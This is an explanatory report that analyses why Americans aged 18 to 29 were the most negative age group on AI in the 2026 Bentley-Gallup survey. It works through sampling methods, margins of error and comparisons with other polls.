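# Why young Americans were the most negative on AI in the 2026 Bentley-Gallup survey

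## The survey and the question it asked

In May 2026, 47% of US adults aged 18 to 29 said that artificial intelligence (AI) does more harm than good, up from 36% a year before. Among all US adults, 39% said so.

Both figures come from the Business in Society survey, which Bentley University and the polling company Gallup have run every year since 2022. For the 2026 survey, Gallup (2026) interviewed 3,270 adults between May 4 and May 11. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reported the AI results on July 28, so the news coverage of late July describes opinions given eleven weeks earlier.

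Bentley, a university in Waltham, Massachusetts, that specializes in business, pays for the public opinion survey. *Bentley-Gallup Business in Society Initiative*, a profile on the website of AACSB, an association of business schools, gives the university's reasons. Bentley holds that companies can do good in the world, wanted to know whether Americans agree, and hoped the answers would change how executives lead. A committee of Bentley academics and staff steers the project. The survey repeats some questions every year, and Bentley and Gallup write the rest together to cover current topics. AI became one of those topics in the second wave, in May 2023.

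Bentley, the survey's sponsor, has a favorable view of business. The foreword to Gallup's *Force for Good Report* (2022), the first in the series, states a strong belief in the power of business to meet society's needs. That outlook gives Bentley no obvious motive to make AI look bad. It probably matters more for the setting of the AI questions, which appear in a survey mostly about companies, including their prices, their politics and how they treat their staff. Some respondents may well have had companies in mind when they judged AI.

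### How Gallup finds its respondents

Gallup draws its respondents from the Gallup Panel, a group of roughly 100,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys. Gallup says it recruits members by dialing random landline and cellphone numbers or writing to random home addresses, and people can't volunteer. The panel is therefore probability-based, meaning every household has a known chance of being invited. Statisticians need to know that chance to estimate how far a result may be from the truth. With opt-in panels, which recruit through online advertisements and customer lists, Gallup points out that nobody knows how likely any given person was to end up in one.

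Although Gallup invites people at random, those who take part are not a random sample. Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response to a 15-minute survey open for a week at about 40%. At those rates, roughly four in every hundred people Gallup first approaches answer a given survey, before counting those who have since left the panel. People under 30 leave faster than most. Gallup tries to compensate by mailing invitations to households likely to contain a young adult, paying more to members of groups that seldom respond (the average reward is around $5), and accounting for uneven response when it draws each sample.

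Gallup weights the responses, starting with a base weight that reflects each respondent's chance of selection. It then adjusts the weights until the sample matches the adult population on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region, using government figures from the Current Population Survey. If young adults made up 20% of the population but only 10% of respondents, for example, each young respondent would count about twice. This gives young adults the right share of the result, but it cannot correct for any difference in views on technology between young people who stay on a survey panel for years and those who quit after a month.

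The 2023, 2024 and 2025 waves were web surveys, and Gallup can reach only about 80,000 of its panel members by email. In its 2022 notes, Gallup said that including people without internet access matters most on topics related to internet use, and AI is surely such a topic. Leaving them out probably affects the figures for older adults more than those for people under 30, few of whom lack access.

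### The three questions on AI

The survey's report for 2025 gives the wording of the question behind the 47% (Gallup, 2025). The question begins "In your opinion, does artificial intelligence…?" and the answer choices are more harm than good, equal amounts of harm and good, or more good than harm. A group's harm share is the percentage of the group who choose "more harm than good."

Another question is, "In general, how much do you trust businesses to use artificial intelligence responsibly?" People can answer "a lot", "some", "not much" or "not at all", and Gallup usually combines the top two and reports them as trust. Bentley University's *Business in Society Report 2026* (2026) leaves out "In general" when it gives the question. The remaining question is about how AI will affect the total number of US jobs over the next ten years. In the first results, which Bentley released through PR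 Newswire (2023), 75% of adults expected a decrease, 19% no effect and 6% an increase.

The harm question does not define AI or specify who is harmed or helped, so one respondent may be thinking of a chatbot that does homework and another of fake videos or layoffs. The jobs question is about the whole country, so a student's answer may not match what they expect for their own career. None of the three questions is about people's reasons for their answers, so any explanation of young adults' answers has to draw on how those answers correlate and on evidence from outside the survey.

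The answers are correlated. In Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 88% of the people who saw more harm than good in AI expected it to reduce jobs, compared with 59% of those who saw more good. The first group was also far more likely to have no trust at all in businesses' use of AI (55% to 16%). These differences do not show which belief came first. Someone may turn against AI out of fear for jobs, or may dislike it for some other reason and then expect the worst of it on every question. Expecting job losses is also not enough to make a person call AI harmful on balance, since most of the people who saw more good in AI expected them too.

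### What the middle answer does

In 2026, 52% of all adults chose "equal amounts of harm and good", 39% said more harm, and 9% said more good. Of the 48% who took a side, about four in five said more harm.

The same results can be summarized more favorably, since 61% of adults think AI does at least as much good as harm. Bentley grouped answers this way in its 2023 release, counting people who said AI does equal good and harm with those who said it does more good. It therefore reported a more positive view among Asian adults (71%) and Black adults (67%) than among White adults (59%). Both ways of grouping the answers are correct, but they leave very different impressions.

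The meaning of the middle answer is less clear. Gallup's 2024 article treats it as a belief that AI has a "net neutral effect", and plenty of people presumably do believe that. But the three answers add up to 100% in every wave from 2023 to 2026, with no share for the undecided, whereas 9% were unsure on a tariffs question in the 2025 survey. People with no view on AI seem to have had little choice but to pick the middle answer or skip the question.

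Polls without a middle option suggest which way people in the middle lean. In March, the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that 55% thought AI would do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives, while 34% thought it would do more good than harm. An ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, which Political Wire's *Most Americans Say AI Is Bad for Society* (2026) reported in October, found that 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good. The harm figures are 16 to 18 percentage points higher than Bentley-Gallup's 39%, and the good figures are 25 to 33 points higher than its 9%. The comparison is rough because the wording and dates differ, but it suggests that many people in the middle would favor AI if they had to choose.

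The 47% of young adults who answered "more harm" passed over an easy neutral answer, so the figure is a stronger result than 47% would be on a two-way question. The harm share can also rise through modest changes of opinion, since people can move to it from the neutral answer without ever having held a favorable view. Among all adults, the harm share rose 8 points between 2025 and 2026, while the neutral share fell 5 points and the favorable share fell 3.

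### How precise the figures are

A percentage point is the difference between two percentages. The harm share among all adults rose from 31% to 39%, an increase of 8 percentage points, or about 26 percent of the earlier figure.

The margin of sampling error is the range around a result that accounts for chance in who is selected to respond. Pollsters normally state it at 95% confidence, which means that if Gallup ran the same survey many times with fresh samples, about 95 in 100 results would fall within the margin of the true figure. In 2025 the margin was ±2.8 points for percentages near 50% and ±1.7 points for those near 10% or 90%, so that year's 31% represents a range of about 28% to 34%. A badly worded question or a skewed set of participants can add error that the margin doesn't include.

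Weighting widens the margin, because a sample in which some people count double is at the mercy of those people's answers. The design effect measures by how much. It is the factor by which weighting and sample design raise the variance of an estimate above that of a simple random sample, and it enters the standard formula as *D*:

margin = 1.96 × √( *D* × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n* )

Here *n* is the number of respondents and *p* is the result as a fraction. If *D* were 1, the 3,007 people in the 2025 wave would give a margin of ±1.8 points for a result of 50%. Gallup's ±2.8 is about 1.57 times as large, and squaring that ratio gives a design effect of about 2.5. So the 3,007 interviews gave about as much information as 1,200 from a simple random sample. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI W38 Topline* (2026), from a summer poll of 1,320 adults, lists a smaller design effect, 1.67, and a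 margin of ±3.48 points.

The same calculation works for the other waves with a published margin:

| Wave | Interview dates | Adults | Margin of sampling error | Design effect this implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | May 8–15 | 5,458 | ±1.8 | 1.8 |
| 2024 | April 29–May 6 | 5,835 | ±2.1 | 2.7 |
| 2025 | May 5–12 | 3,007 | ±2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2026 | May 4–11 | 3,270 | not in Gallup's article | – |

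Neither Gallup's article on the 2026 AI results nor its summary page for the survey gives a margin of error or the number of respondents under 30, so both have to be estimated. If the 2026 design effect fell within the range of the three earlier waves, the margin for all adults was between ±2.3 and ±2.8 points.

The margin of error was certainly wider for young adults, because smaller groups have larger margins. In a May 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), the margin was ±3.8 points for all 1,117 adults, ±5.9 for the 412 Republicans and ±8.7 for the 219 independents. About a fifth of US adults are between 18 and 29, so the Bentley-Gallup sample would include some 650 of them if they took part at the same rate as everyone else. With the 2025 design effect, 650 respondents give a margin of about ±6 points, and 400 respondents nearly ±8. The design effect may be smaller within a single age group than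 in the whole sample, which would narrow both margins. Even so, the 47% is a much less precise estimate than the 39%.

### Age, period and cohort

Gallup sorts adults into four age bands (18 to 29, 30 to 44, 45 to 59, and 60 or over). A difference between bands, or a change in one of them, can reflect age, period, or cohort effects. An age effect comes from a stage of life. For example, people looking for a first job might resent AI, but less so once they have a career. A period effect comes from events that reach everybody at the same time, such as a year of bad news about AI that makes both old and young more negative. A cohort effect belongs to a generation and persists as it ages, so people who were in school when ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 might still distrust AI at fifty.

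Researchers find the effects of age and birth year hard to separate because age is the survey year minus the birth year, so the two always vary together in a single survey. Repeated surveys help a little. The 18-to-29 band covers twelve years of age, so each year about a twelfth of its members turn 30 and are replaced by new 18-year-olds. Even if every newcomer in 2026 had said "more harm" and nobody who left had said so, the turnover would have raised the band's harm share by only about 8 points, less than the reported 11. Unless sampling error inflated the rise, some of the young adults who were in the band both years must have changed their minds between May 2025 and May 2026.

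## What young adults answered, against 2025 and against older adults

Young adults were less negative than older adults when Bentley and Gallup first asked whether AI does more harm than good. In May 2023, 30% of young adults said it did more harm, compared with 40% of all adults. Gallup reports that the share of young adults saying this fell to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026.

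Setting the 47% beside the 39% for all adults understates the difference between young and old, because the 39% includes the young adults themselves. A comparison with adults aged 30 and over is better, and simple arithmetic gives a good estimate of their harm share. About a fifth of US adults are under 30, and Gallup weights its sample to match the population on age, so:

all adults = 0.2 × young adults + 0.8 × adults aged 30 and over

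For 2026 this gives (39 − 0.2 × 47) / 0.8, or 37%. The age gap is therefore 47% minus 37%, or 10 percentage points. A positive gap means young adults were more negative.

| Share saying AI does more harm than good | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young adults (18 to 29) | 30% | 27% | 36% | 47% |
| All adults | 40% | 31% | 31% | 39% |
| Adults aged 30 and over (estimate) | 42% | 32% | 30% | 37% |
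| Age gap in points (estimate) | −12 | −5 | +6 | +10 |

The estimates are fairly robust. Gallup rounds its percentages to whole numbers, which could shift the figure for older adults by up to three-quarters of a point and the gap by a little over one point. If young adults are 18% or 22% of the population, rather than the assumed 20%, the figure for older adults changes by less than half a point.

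They also fit what Gallup and Bentley wrote at the time. Marken and Nicola (2023), in *Three in Four Americans Believe AI Will Reduce Jobs*, Gallup's account of the first results, described younger people as more optimistic about AI than others. A year later, Gallup attributed most of the fall from 40% to 31% to people over 30, and found views among the young mostly unchanged. (The estimates put the two falls at about 10 points and 3 points.)

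In 2023, adults over 30 were about 12 points more likely than younger adults to call AI harmful. By 2025 the order had reversed, and Gallup reported that young adults were the age group most likely to see more harm than good in AI and that skepticism tended to decline with age. Bentley University's *More Americans trust businesses to use AI*, a web page on the 2025 results, introduced the finding with the words "Generation gap?" The age difference was therefore public a year before the 47% made news. Gallup wrote in 2025 that adults over 30 "remain" less concerned than the young, which could be misread to mean that they always had been.

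### When the gap opened

Between May 2024 and May 2025, the harm share rose by 9 points among young adults and fell by about 2 points among older adults. These changes offset each other, so the figure for all adults stayed at 31%.

In 2026, the harm share rose by another 11 points among young adults, but this time it also rose among older adults, by about 7 points. Gallup found that negative perceptions had grown in every age group. If young adults' harm share had risen only as much as older adults' did, it would have reached about 43%, still a record for young adults.

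The gap therefore widened by about 11 points in the first year and about 4 in the second. Explanations that rely on events after May 2025 have trouble accounting for this, because whatever made young adults more negative than older ones had probably begun to affect them by then. Most of the 2026 increase, however, looks like a period effect. The wider age gap and the 2026 increase may have separate causes.

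Young adults accounted for only about 2 of the 8 points by which the harm share of all adults rose. Their own harm share rose 11 points, but they are a fifth of the population. Had their views not changed, the national figure would still have risen from 31% to about 37%.

Gallup points out that the share of Americans who see more harm than good in AI was 39% in 2026, nearly the same as the 40% in the first survey in 2023. But young adults made up about 24% of that group in 2026, up from about 15% in 2023. Young adults are 17 points more negative than they were in 2023, while adults over 30 are still some 5 points less negative, despite the recent rise.

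### The three older age groups

Treating everyone over 30 as one group hides differences among them, since it puts a 31-year-old in the same category as a retired person. Gallup's text on the 2026 results doesn't give harm shares for people aged 30 to 44, 45 to 59, or 60 and over. But young adults had the highest harm share of the four age groups in 2025, at 36%, and the largest increase over the next year, at 11 points. The other groups' shares must therefore have been below young adults' 47% in 2026, which made young adults the most negative group that year as well.

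It is harder to tell how far below 47% each group was. If skepticism still tended to decline with age in 2026, as it did in 2025, people aged 30 to 44 were probably above the 37% average for older adults and the oldest were probably below it. But the decline may not have been steady. Gallup's *Americans Aren't Sold on Businesses Using AI in Advertising* (2026) reports negative views of AI-made advertising among 66%, 51%, 38% and 46% of the four age groups, from youngest to oldest.

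A sharp drop in the harm share at about age 30 would suggest a cause specific to students and people starting work, while a gradual decline would suggest something that varies more smoothly with age, such as time spent online. An average for everyone over 30 is compatible with both patterns.

### Could the 11-point rise be chance?

The answer depends on how many young adults took part. Without that number, the figures below are only illustrative. They assume 400 or 600 respondents under 30 in each wave and a design effect of 2.5, which both of Gallup's published margins of error for 2025 imply.

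A change between two surveys is less certain than the result of either one, because both samples may be off, and they may be off in opposite directions. The margin for a change combines the two errors:

margin of change = 1.96 × √( *D* × *p*₁ × (1 − *p*₁) / *n*₁ + *D* × *p*₂ × (1 − *p*₂) / *n*₂ )

*D* is the design effect, and the subscripts 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later surveys. With 400 young adults in each wave, the 2025 result of 36% contributes 2.5 × 0.36 × 0.64 / 400 = 0.00144, and the 2026 result of 47% contributes 0.00156. The square root of their sum is 0.055, and multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of 0.107, a little under 11 points. With 600 in each wave, the margin is a little under 9 points.

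The same method works for the other comparisons, if the rest of each sample counts as adults over 30:

| Comparison | Size in points | Margin with 400 young adults | Margin with 600 young adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise among young adults, 2025 to 2026 | 11 | ±11 | ±9 |
| Rise among young adults, 2024 to 2026 | 20 | ±10 | ±8 |
| Rise among adults over 30, 2025 to 2026 | 7 | ±4 | ±4 |
| Age gap in 2025 | 6 | ±8 | ±7 |
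| Age gap in 2026 | 10 | ±8 | ±7 |
| Widening of the gap, 2024 to 2025 | 11 | ±11 | ±9 |
| Widening of the gap, 2025 to 2026 | 4 | ±11 | ±10 |

The 11-point rise is borderline with 400 young adults in each wave and reasonably firm with 600. The margin of error would equal the rise at about 380. If the design effect were 1.8, as in the 2023 wave, the margin with 400 would shrink to about ±9 points. Rounding adds a little more doubt, because the unrounded figures behind 36% and 47% could be anywhere from 10 to 12 points apart.

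The harm share among young adults very likely rose between 2025 and 2026, but even with 600 respondents in each wave, the true increase could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points. The 11-point estimate may also be too high, because Gallup drew attention to the age group that had changed the most. When several groups are measured with error, the largest change is often partly due to chance.

The rise since 2024 is much less likely to be due to chance. At 20 points, it is about twice its margin of error, and the table probably overstates that margin, since the 2024 wave had nearly twice as many respondents as the 2025 wave and presumably more young adults. Chance would be a plausible explanation only if Gallup had interviewed about 110 or fewer people under 30 in each wave. Starting from 2024 does make the rise look larger, because that year was the low point of the series. Measured from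 2023, the rise is 17 points, still well beyond a margin of about ±10.

Turnover in the age group can't explain the increase either. Over two years, about a sixth of 18-to-29-year-olds age out and are replaced by younger people, which could add at most 17 points.

Young adults' increase in 2026 was 4 points larger than older adults', with a margin of error of ±10 or ±11 points. Young adults may therefore have moved much more than older adults that year, the same amount, or somewhat less. Establishing a difference that small would take a survey of roughly 20,000 people each year. Gallup's statement that young adults had the largest increase is accurate for its sample but is weak evidence about the population.

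The evidence for the reversal itself is stronger. The gap went from about −12 in 2023 to +10 in 2026, a swing of 22 points, which is around twice its margin of error. The timing is less certain. The 6-point gap in 2025 is within its margin of error, so young and older adults may have been about level that year and crossed later. On the estimates alone, half of the swing came between 2024 and 2025, and about a third between 2023 and 2024.

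### Trust in businesses' use of AI

Young adults also became less likely to trust businesses to use AI responsibly. The share with "some" or "a lot" of trust fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026, while the share with no trust at all rose from 29% to 41%. The share answering "not much" stayed at around 40%.

Applying the earlier arithmetic to this question and to the one on jobs gives estimates for adults over 30:

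| Answer | Young adults, 2025 | Over 30, 2025 | Young adults, 2026 | Over 30, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some or a lot of trust in businesses' use of AI | 30% | 31% | 20% | 29% |
| AI will reduce the number of US jobs | 62% | 76% | 75% | 80% |

Trust barely differed by age in 2025. Marken and Nicola had found the same in 2023, when trust was low in every age group. A gap of about 9 points appeared in 2026. Bentley University reports that 79% of young adults don't trust businesses to use AI, the highest share of any age group.

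Young adults also account for much more of the national decline in trust than of the national rise in the harm share. Trust among all adults fell from 31% to 27%, and about half of that drop came from young adults, who are a fifth of the population. Among political groups, trust fell most among Republicans, from 41% to 35%, but it fell further among young adults.

The rise in complete distrust may be even more concentrated among young adults. In 2025, Gallup found that 28% of all adults had no trust at all in businesses' use of AI. Harici's *US public trust in artificial intelligence drops*, a news report on the 2026 results, gives 31% for 2026. If that is right, complete distrust rose by 12 points among young adults but stayed at about 28% among people over 30. This estimate is less reliable than the others because Harici's report gives the wrong year for one of the earlier harm shares.

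Trust in companies' use of AI rose in every major demographic group between 2023 and 2025, according to Gallup, and the share of all adults with at least some trust rose from 21% to 31%. Young adults therefore became more trusting over the same two years in which their harm share rose from 30% to 36%. Their trust did not fall until 2026, when their harm share rose again. Distrust of companies may have contributed to that latest rise, but it is unlikely to have started the increase.

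The 10-point fall in trust is slightly larger than its margin of sampling error if Gallup interviewed 400 young adults in each wave (±9), and more clearly larger if it interviewed 600 (±8). The 12-point rise in complete distrust exceeds its margin in both cases. These results don't separately confirm the rise in the harm share, because the same people answered all the questions. If the 2026 sample included unusually gloomy young adults, every measure would have worsened. Evidence from other samples is a better check on the rise in the harm share.

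### Expected job losses

Young adults were initially the least pessimistic age group about AI's effect on jobs, but their pessimism has been rising toward that of older adults. In 2023, about two-thirds of young adults expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Marken and Nicola found that this share rose with age, to 72% among people aged 30 to 44, 79% among those aged 45 to 59 and 80% among those 60 and over.

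By 2025 young adults were, if anything, a little less worried, with 62% expecting job losses. They were also the most hopeful age group, with 14% expecting AI to increase the number of jobs, compared with 6% to 9% in the other groups. Gallup noted that the same group was the most negative on the harm question, and concluded that optimism about job growth does not necessarily mean optimism about AI overall.

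In 2026, 75% of young adults expected job losses, up 13 points from a year earlier, and only 5% expected AI to create jobs on balance, down from 14%. Semafor reports 6% for all adults, so young adults no longer stand out on this question. The drop in expected gains accounts for about 9 of the 13 points, and the other 4 came from a smaller share who thought AI would make no difference. The rise in expected losses and the fall in expected gains both exceed their margins of error, even with only 400 young adults in each wave.

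Older adults also became more pessimistic about jobs. Among people aged 45 to 59, the share expecting job losses rose from 75% to 84%, 9 points above young adults. The estimate for everyone over 30 is about 80%, which is 5 points above young adults and within the margin of error for such a comparison. Young adults are clearly not the most pessimistic age group about jobs, though they may no longer be the least pessimistic.

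The age pattern for jobs is nearly the reverse of the pattern for harm. People aged 45 to 59 are more likely than young adults to expect AI to destroy jobs, but less likely to say that it does more harm than good. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of young adults who said AI does more harm than good rose, even though the share expecting job losses did not. Expectations about the number of jobs nationally therefore cannot explain the age gap by themselves, although young adults' fears for their own first jobs might.

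Young adults were less worried than older adults about at least one use of AI, helping students with homework or studying. When Gallup asked about this in 2025, 56% of young adults were concerned, compared with 65% to 78% in the older age groups.

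## Whether other polls find the same age pattern

Other polls also show that young adults have turned against AI since 2024, but not all of them show that young adults are now the most negative age group. Young adults are the most negative when pollsters ask people to predict AI's effect on society or the country. When the questions are about feelings or daily life, young adults answer much as older people do, and in one large poll the age group most concerned about AI is people 65 or over.

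### Forecasts of AI's impact

A Pew Research Center survey comes closest to reproducing the Bentley-Gallup result. From February 17 to 23, 2026, Pew asked 5,119 adults on its probability-based panel how AI would affect society and them personally over the next 20 years. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact on society, 16% expected a positive one, 31% expected equal amounts of each, and 13% weren't sure.

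Pew Research Center's *Young adults are more skeptical about AI’s future impact* (2026) reports that 48% of young adults expected AI to have a negative impact on society. The arithmetic used earlier for the Bentley-Gallup survey puts the share among adults over 30 at about 38%. This 10-point gap matches Bentley-Gallup's for 2026, and Pew found it almost three months earlier.

In *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center reports results for a similar question, about AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years. The center surveyed 1,330 adults between February 17 and March 20 and 1,320 between June 16 and July 19, and most took part both times. Young adults were the most negative group in both waves.

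| Share expecting a negative impact (2026) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On society, over 20 years (February) | 48% | 39% | 38% | 35% |
| On themselves, over 20 years (February) | 37% | 30% | 28% | 28% |
| On the US, over 10 years (February–March) | 53% | 47% | 36% | 32% |
| On the US, over 10 years (June–July) | 47% | 42% | 40% | 30% |

Annenberg surveyed just over 200 young adults in each wave, so their figures have a margin of error of about ±9 points. The drop from 53% to 47% may well be due to chance. The summer gap between young adults and everyone over 30 was about 9 points, which is no larger than the gap's own margin of error.

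Annenberg also asked about 13 areas, some in each wave. Young adults were the most negative group on nine of them and tied for most negative on two more. On the other two, mental health and government services, people aged 30 to 49 were more negative. The youngest and oldest groups differed most on the environment, where 67% of young adults and 35% of people 65 and over expected a negative impact. On jobs, the figures were 69% and 50%. Even on medical research, where most adults expected AI to do good, a quarter of young adults expected a negative impact, compared with 9% of the oldest group.

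Fear about jobs alone probably wouldn't produce negative answers on so many topics. But people who dislike AI for one reason may rate it poorly on everything else, so these answers don't prove that young adults have many separate objections.

### People who aren't sure

Older people look less negative in Pew's February survey partly because more of them were unsure, which lowers the share giving a negative answer. When asked about society, 21% of people 65 and over weren't sure, compared with 8% of young adults. When asked about themselves, 29% of the older group and 12% of the younger group weren't sure. The questions looked 20 years ahead, which may explain some of the older group's uncertainty.

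Excluding unsure respondents, 52% of young adults and 44% of people 65 and over expected AI to have a negative impact on society, which narrows the gap from 13 points to 8. On the question about personal impact, the gap narrows from 9 points to about 3. Excluding unsure people assumes they would have split the same way as the rest of their age group, which may be wrong.

Unfamiliarity with AI probably explains some of the unsure answers. In Annenberg's first wave, 23% of people who hadn't used AI in the past month were unsure of its effect on the country, compared with 5% of heavy users. A quarter of people 65 and over hadn't used it, twice the share among young adults. But uncertainty doesn't explain Annenberg's age gap. In the summer wave, 9% of young adults and 12% of the oldest group were unsure, and leaving them out barely changes the gap.

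These surveys also offer some evidence on whether negative opinion drops sharply at about age 30 or declines gradually, which Gallup's text on the 2026 results leaves open. Pew's results suggest a sharp drop. The share who are negative about AI's effect on society falls 9 points between young adults and people aged 30 to 49, then only 4 points across the older groups. Excluding respondents who were unsure, the shares from youngest to oldest are 52%, 44%, 43% and 44%. Annenberg's results decline more steadily with age. Pew's sample is nearly four times as large, so I would give its pattern more weight, but its 30-to-49 group is wide enough to hide a gradual decline among people in their thirties.

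### Concern and excitement

Pew asked a different kind of question from June 22 to 28, 2026, this time of 3,488 adults. It asked whether the increased use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) gives these results:

| Feeling about AI in daily life (June 2026) | 18–29 | 30–49 | 50–64 | 65 and over |
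|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited | 55% | 51% | 47% | 59% |
| More excited than concerned | 11% | 12% | 8% | 4% |

The oldest group was the most concerned, although in February it had been the least likely to expect a negative impact on society. Both results can be right, because a 70-year-old who has no idea how AI will turn out may still be uneasy about it. The June results have no "not sure" category for such a person.

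The question also measures concern relative to excitement. A person with no excitement about AI needs only mild concern to count as "more concerned than excited," and very few people over 65 are excited. Young adults are more likely to have some excitement to offset their concern, and about a third of them felt both equally.

Age matters even less when people rate their concern by itself. In March, 78% of Gen Z adults said they were very or somewhat concerned about AI, as did 81% of Millennials, 79% of Gen X and 82% of Baby Boomers (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Young adults are the most likely to judge that AI's harms outweigh its benefits, at least when they can also answer that the two are equal, but the Bentley-Gallup result doesn't mean that they are the most worried about AI.

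### Harm or good, with no middle answer

Quinnipiac's question about whether AI does more harm or good in people's day-to-day lives resembles Bentley-Gallup's but has no middle answer. The 2026 poll surveyed 1,397 adults by phone from March 19 to 23. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which surveyed 1,562 adults from April 3 to 7, 2025, provides the baseline. Quinnipiac groups people by generation, and its Gen Z adults, born from 1997 on, are nearly the same age group as the young adults in other polls.

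| AI in day-to-day life | Gen Z | Millennials | Gen X | Baby Boomers | Silent Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More harm, April 2025 | 42% | 40% | 42% | 51% | 43% |
| More harm, March 2026 | 55% | 52% | 57% | 58% | 48% |
| More good, April 2025 | 47% | 44% | 40% | 30% | 23% |
| More good, March 2026 | 36% | 40% | 33% | 33% | 22% |

Gen Z was not the most negative generation in either year. In April 2025 it was the most favorable, with 47% expecting more good. A month later, young adults were the most negative age group in the Bentley-Gallup survey.

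The polls probably differ mainly because Quinnipiac didn't offer a middle answer. In 2026, 47% of young adults chose "more harm" in the Bentley-Gallup survey and 55% did in Quinnipiac's, a difference of 8 points. For adults over 30, the estimates are 37% and 55%, a difference of 18 points. The 2025 surveys have a similar pattern, with differences of 6 points for young adults and about 15 for everyone else. Many older adults seem to lean mildly against AI and choose "more harm" only when they can't answer "equal".

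Young adults' negative opinions also appear to be stronger. In Annenberg's summer wave, 30% of young adults expected AI to have a very negative impact on the country, about twice the share among people over 50. When a question lets people with mild opinions choose a middle answer, young adults will tend to stand out as more negative.

Quinnipiac's focus on daily life may partly explain why its results differ, but Pew's February survey suggests the effect is small. Pew's age gap was about 10 points on questions about society and 8 on questions about people's own lives. People may also answer differently by phone than on the web, and Quinnipiac's differences between generations are small enough to be due to chance. If a fifth of its 2026 respondents were Gen Z, the margin of error for that group would be about ±7 points.

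The age pattern also depends on the subject of the question. In 2025, 64% of Gen Z expected AI to do more harm than good in education, compared with 53% or less of every older generation. In 2026 the figure for Gen Z was 68%, about the same as for Millennials (66%) and Gen X (67%). On jobs, a gap opened between Gen Z and Millennials. In 2025, 61% of each expected AI to reduce job opportunities, but in 2026 the figures were 81% for Gen Z and 71% for Millennials.

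Unlike Quinnipiac, Pew and Bentley-Gallup didn't find young adults much more pessimistic about jobs than older adults. In Pew's June survey, 73% of young adults expected AI to lead to fewer US jobs over the next 20 years, as did 74% of people aged 30 to 49 and 72% of those aged 50 to 64. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, older adults were slightly more pessimistic than young adults. Quinnipiac asked about "job opportunities for people," which may make respondents think of looking for work, while Pew and Bentley-Gallup asked about the number of jobs in the country.

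### Oneself or the country

People tend to expect better of AI in their own lives than in society. *How do voters feel about AI?* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which half of voters called AI a good thing in day-to-day life, but only 37% called it a good thing for society in general.

Young people show a similar split between what they expect from AI for themselves and for the country. Just Capital, a nonprofit that rates companies on how they treat workers and the public, commissioned a survey of 1,007 adults aged 18 to 25 from August 24 to 28, 2026. *Does Gen Z Feel Ready To Thrive In an AI-Powered Economy?* (2026) reports that 42% expected AI to do more good than harm for them personally. For the country as a whole, 32% expected more good and 42% expected more harm. The Bentley-Gallup question doesn't specify who is harmed, so young adults who expect to benefit from AI themselves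 could still answer "more harm."

But this split between answers about society and answers about oneself doesn't explain why young adults are more negative than older ones, because it appears at every age. In Pew's February survey, the share of young adults who gave a negative answer was 11 points lower when the question was about themselves than when it was about society. In the older groups, it was 7 to 10 points lower. Young adults were the most negative on both questions.

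Young adults in Pew's survey were also more likely to expect AI to have a negative impact on them personally (37%) than a positive one (20%). The Harvard Institute of Politics' *Harvard Youth Poll* (2025) surveyed 2,040 people aged 18 to 29 from November 3 to 7, 2025, and found that 44% expected AI to take opportunities away from them, while 14% expected it to create more. Just Capital's more hopeful result may be due to its broader question, its younger respondents or the way it found them.

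Jobs are the only topic on which asking people about their own situation clearly changes which age group looks most negative. In Quinnipiac's 2026 poll, Gen Z was the generation most likely to expect fewer job opportunities, but Gen Z workers were less likely than Millennial workers to be concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete (26% versus 34%). In Annenberg's first wave, 29% of young adults worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 44% of people aged 30 to 49. Both questions are about jobs people already have, so they don't measure the fear of never getting one.

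### Polls of volunteers

In several polls that use opt-in panels, young adults appear less negative than older people. YouGov, which surveys people who sign up online, found in mid-February that younger adults were more likely than older adults to trust AI, although most people in every age group did not trust it (YouGov, 2026).

 

In the same poll, young adults were slightly less negative than average about AI's effect on the economy, with 42% of people under 30 negative compared with 45% of all adults (Draeger, 2026, *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence*). Annenberg, which uses a probability-based panel, found young adults more negative than average at about the same time, with 45% of them expecting a negative effect on the economy compared with 38% of all adults.

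The two kinds of panel also differ on jobs. CBS News (2026) surveyed 2,064 adults with YouGov from May 13 to 15, just after the Bentley-Gallup interviews ended, and found younger people somewhat less likely than older people to expect job losses. In a YouGov poll from May 9 to 11, young adults were more likely than older people to think that everyone would benefit from AI's economic gains, but also more likely to worry that AI would replace jobs they depend on.

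Probability-based polls deserve more trust here, especially on the views of young people. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, leaves opt-in polls out of his comparison and gives an example of how they can fail. In one opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew put the same question to its randomly recruited panel, 3% did. People who volunteer for online surveys may also be more comfortable with technology than others their age.

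The same caution applies to Just Capital's survey. The Harris Poll ran it online and measured its precision with a Bayesian credible interval, a method pollsters commonly use for non-random samples.

### Later polls, and Europe

Polls from the fall of 2026 show no sign that opinion has recovered since May. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 53% of adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% expected more good, almost the same shares as in March. In October, 64% of Americans told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

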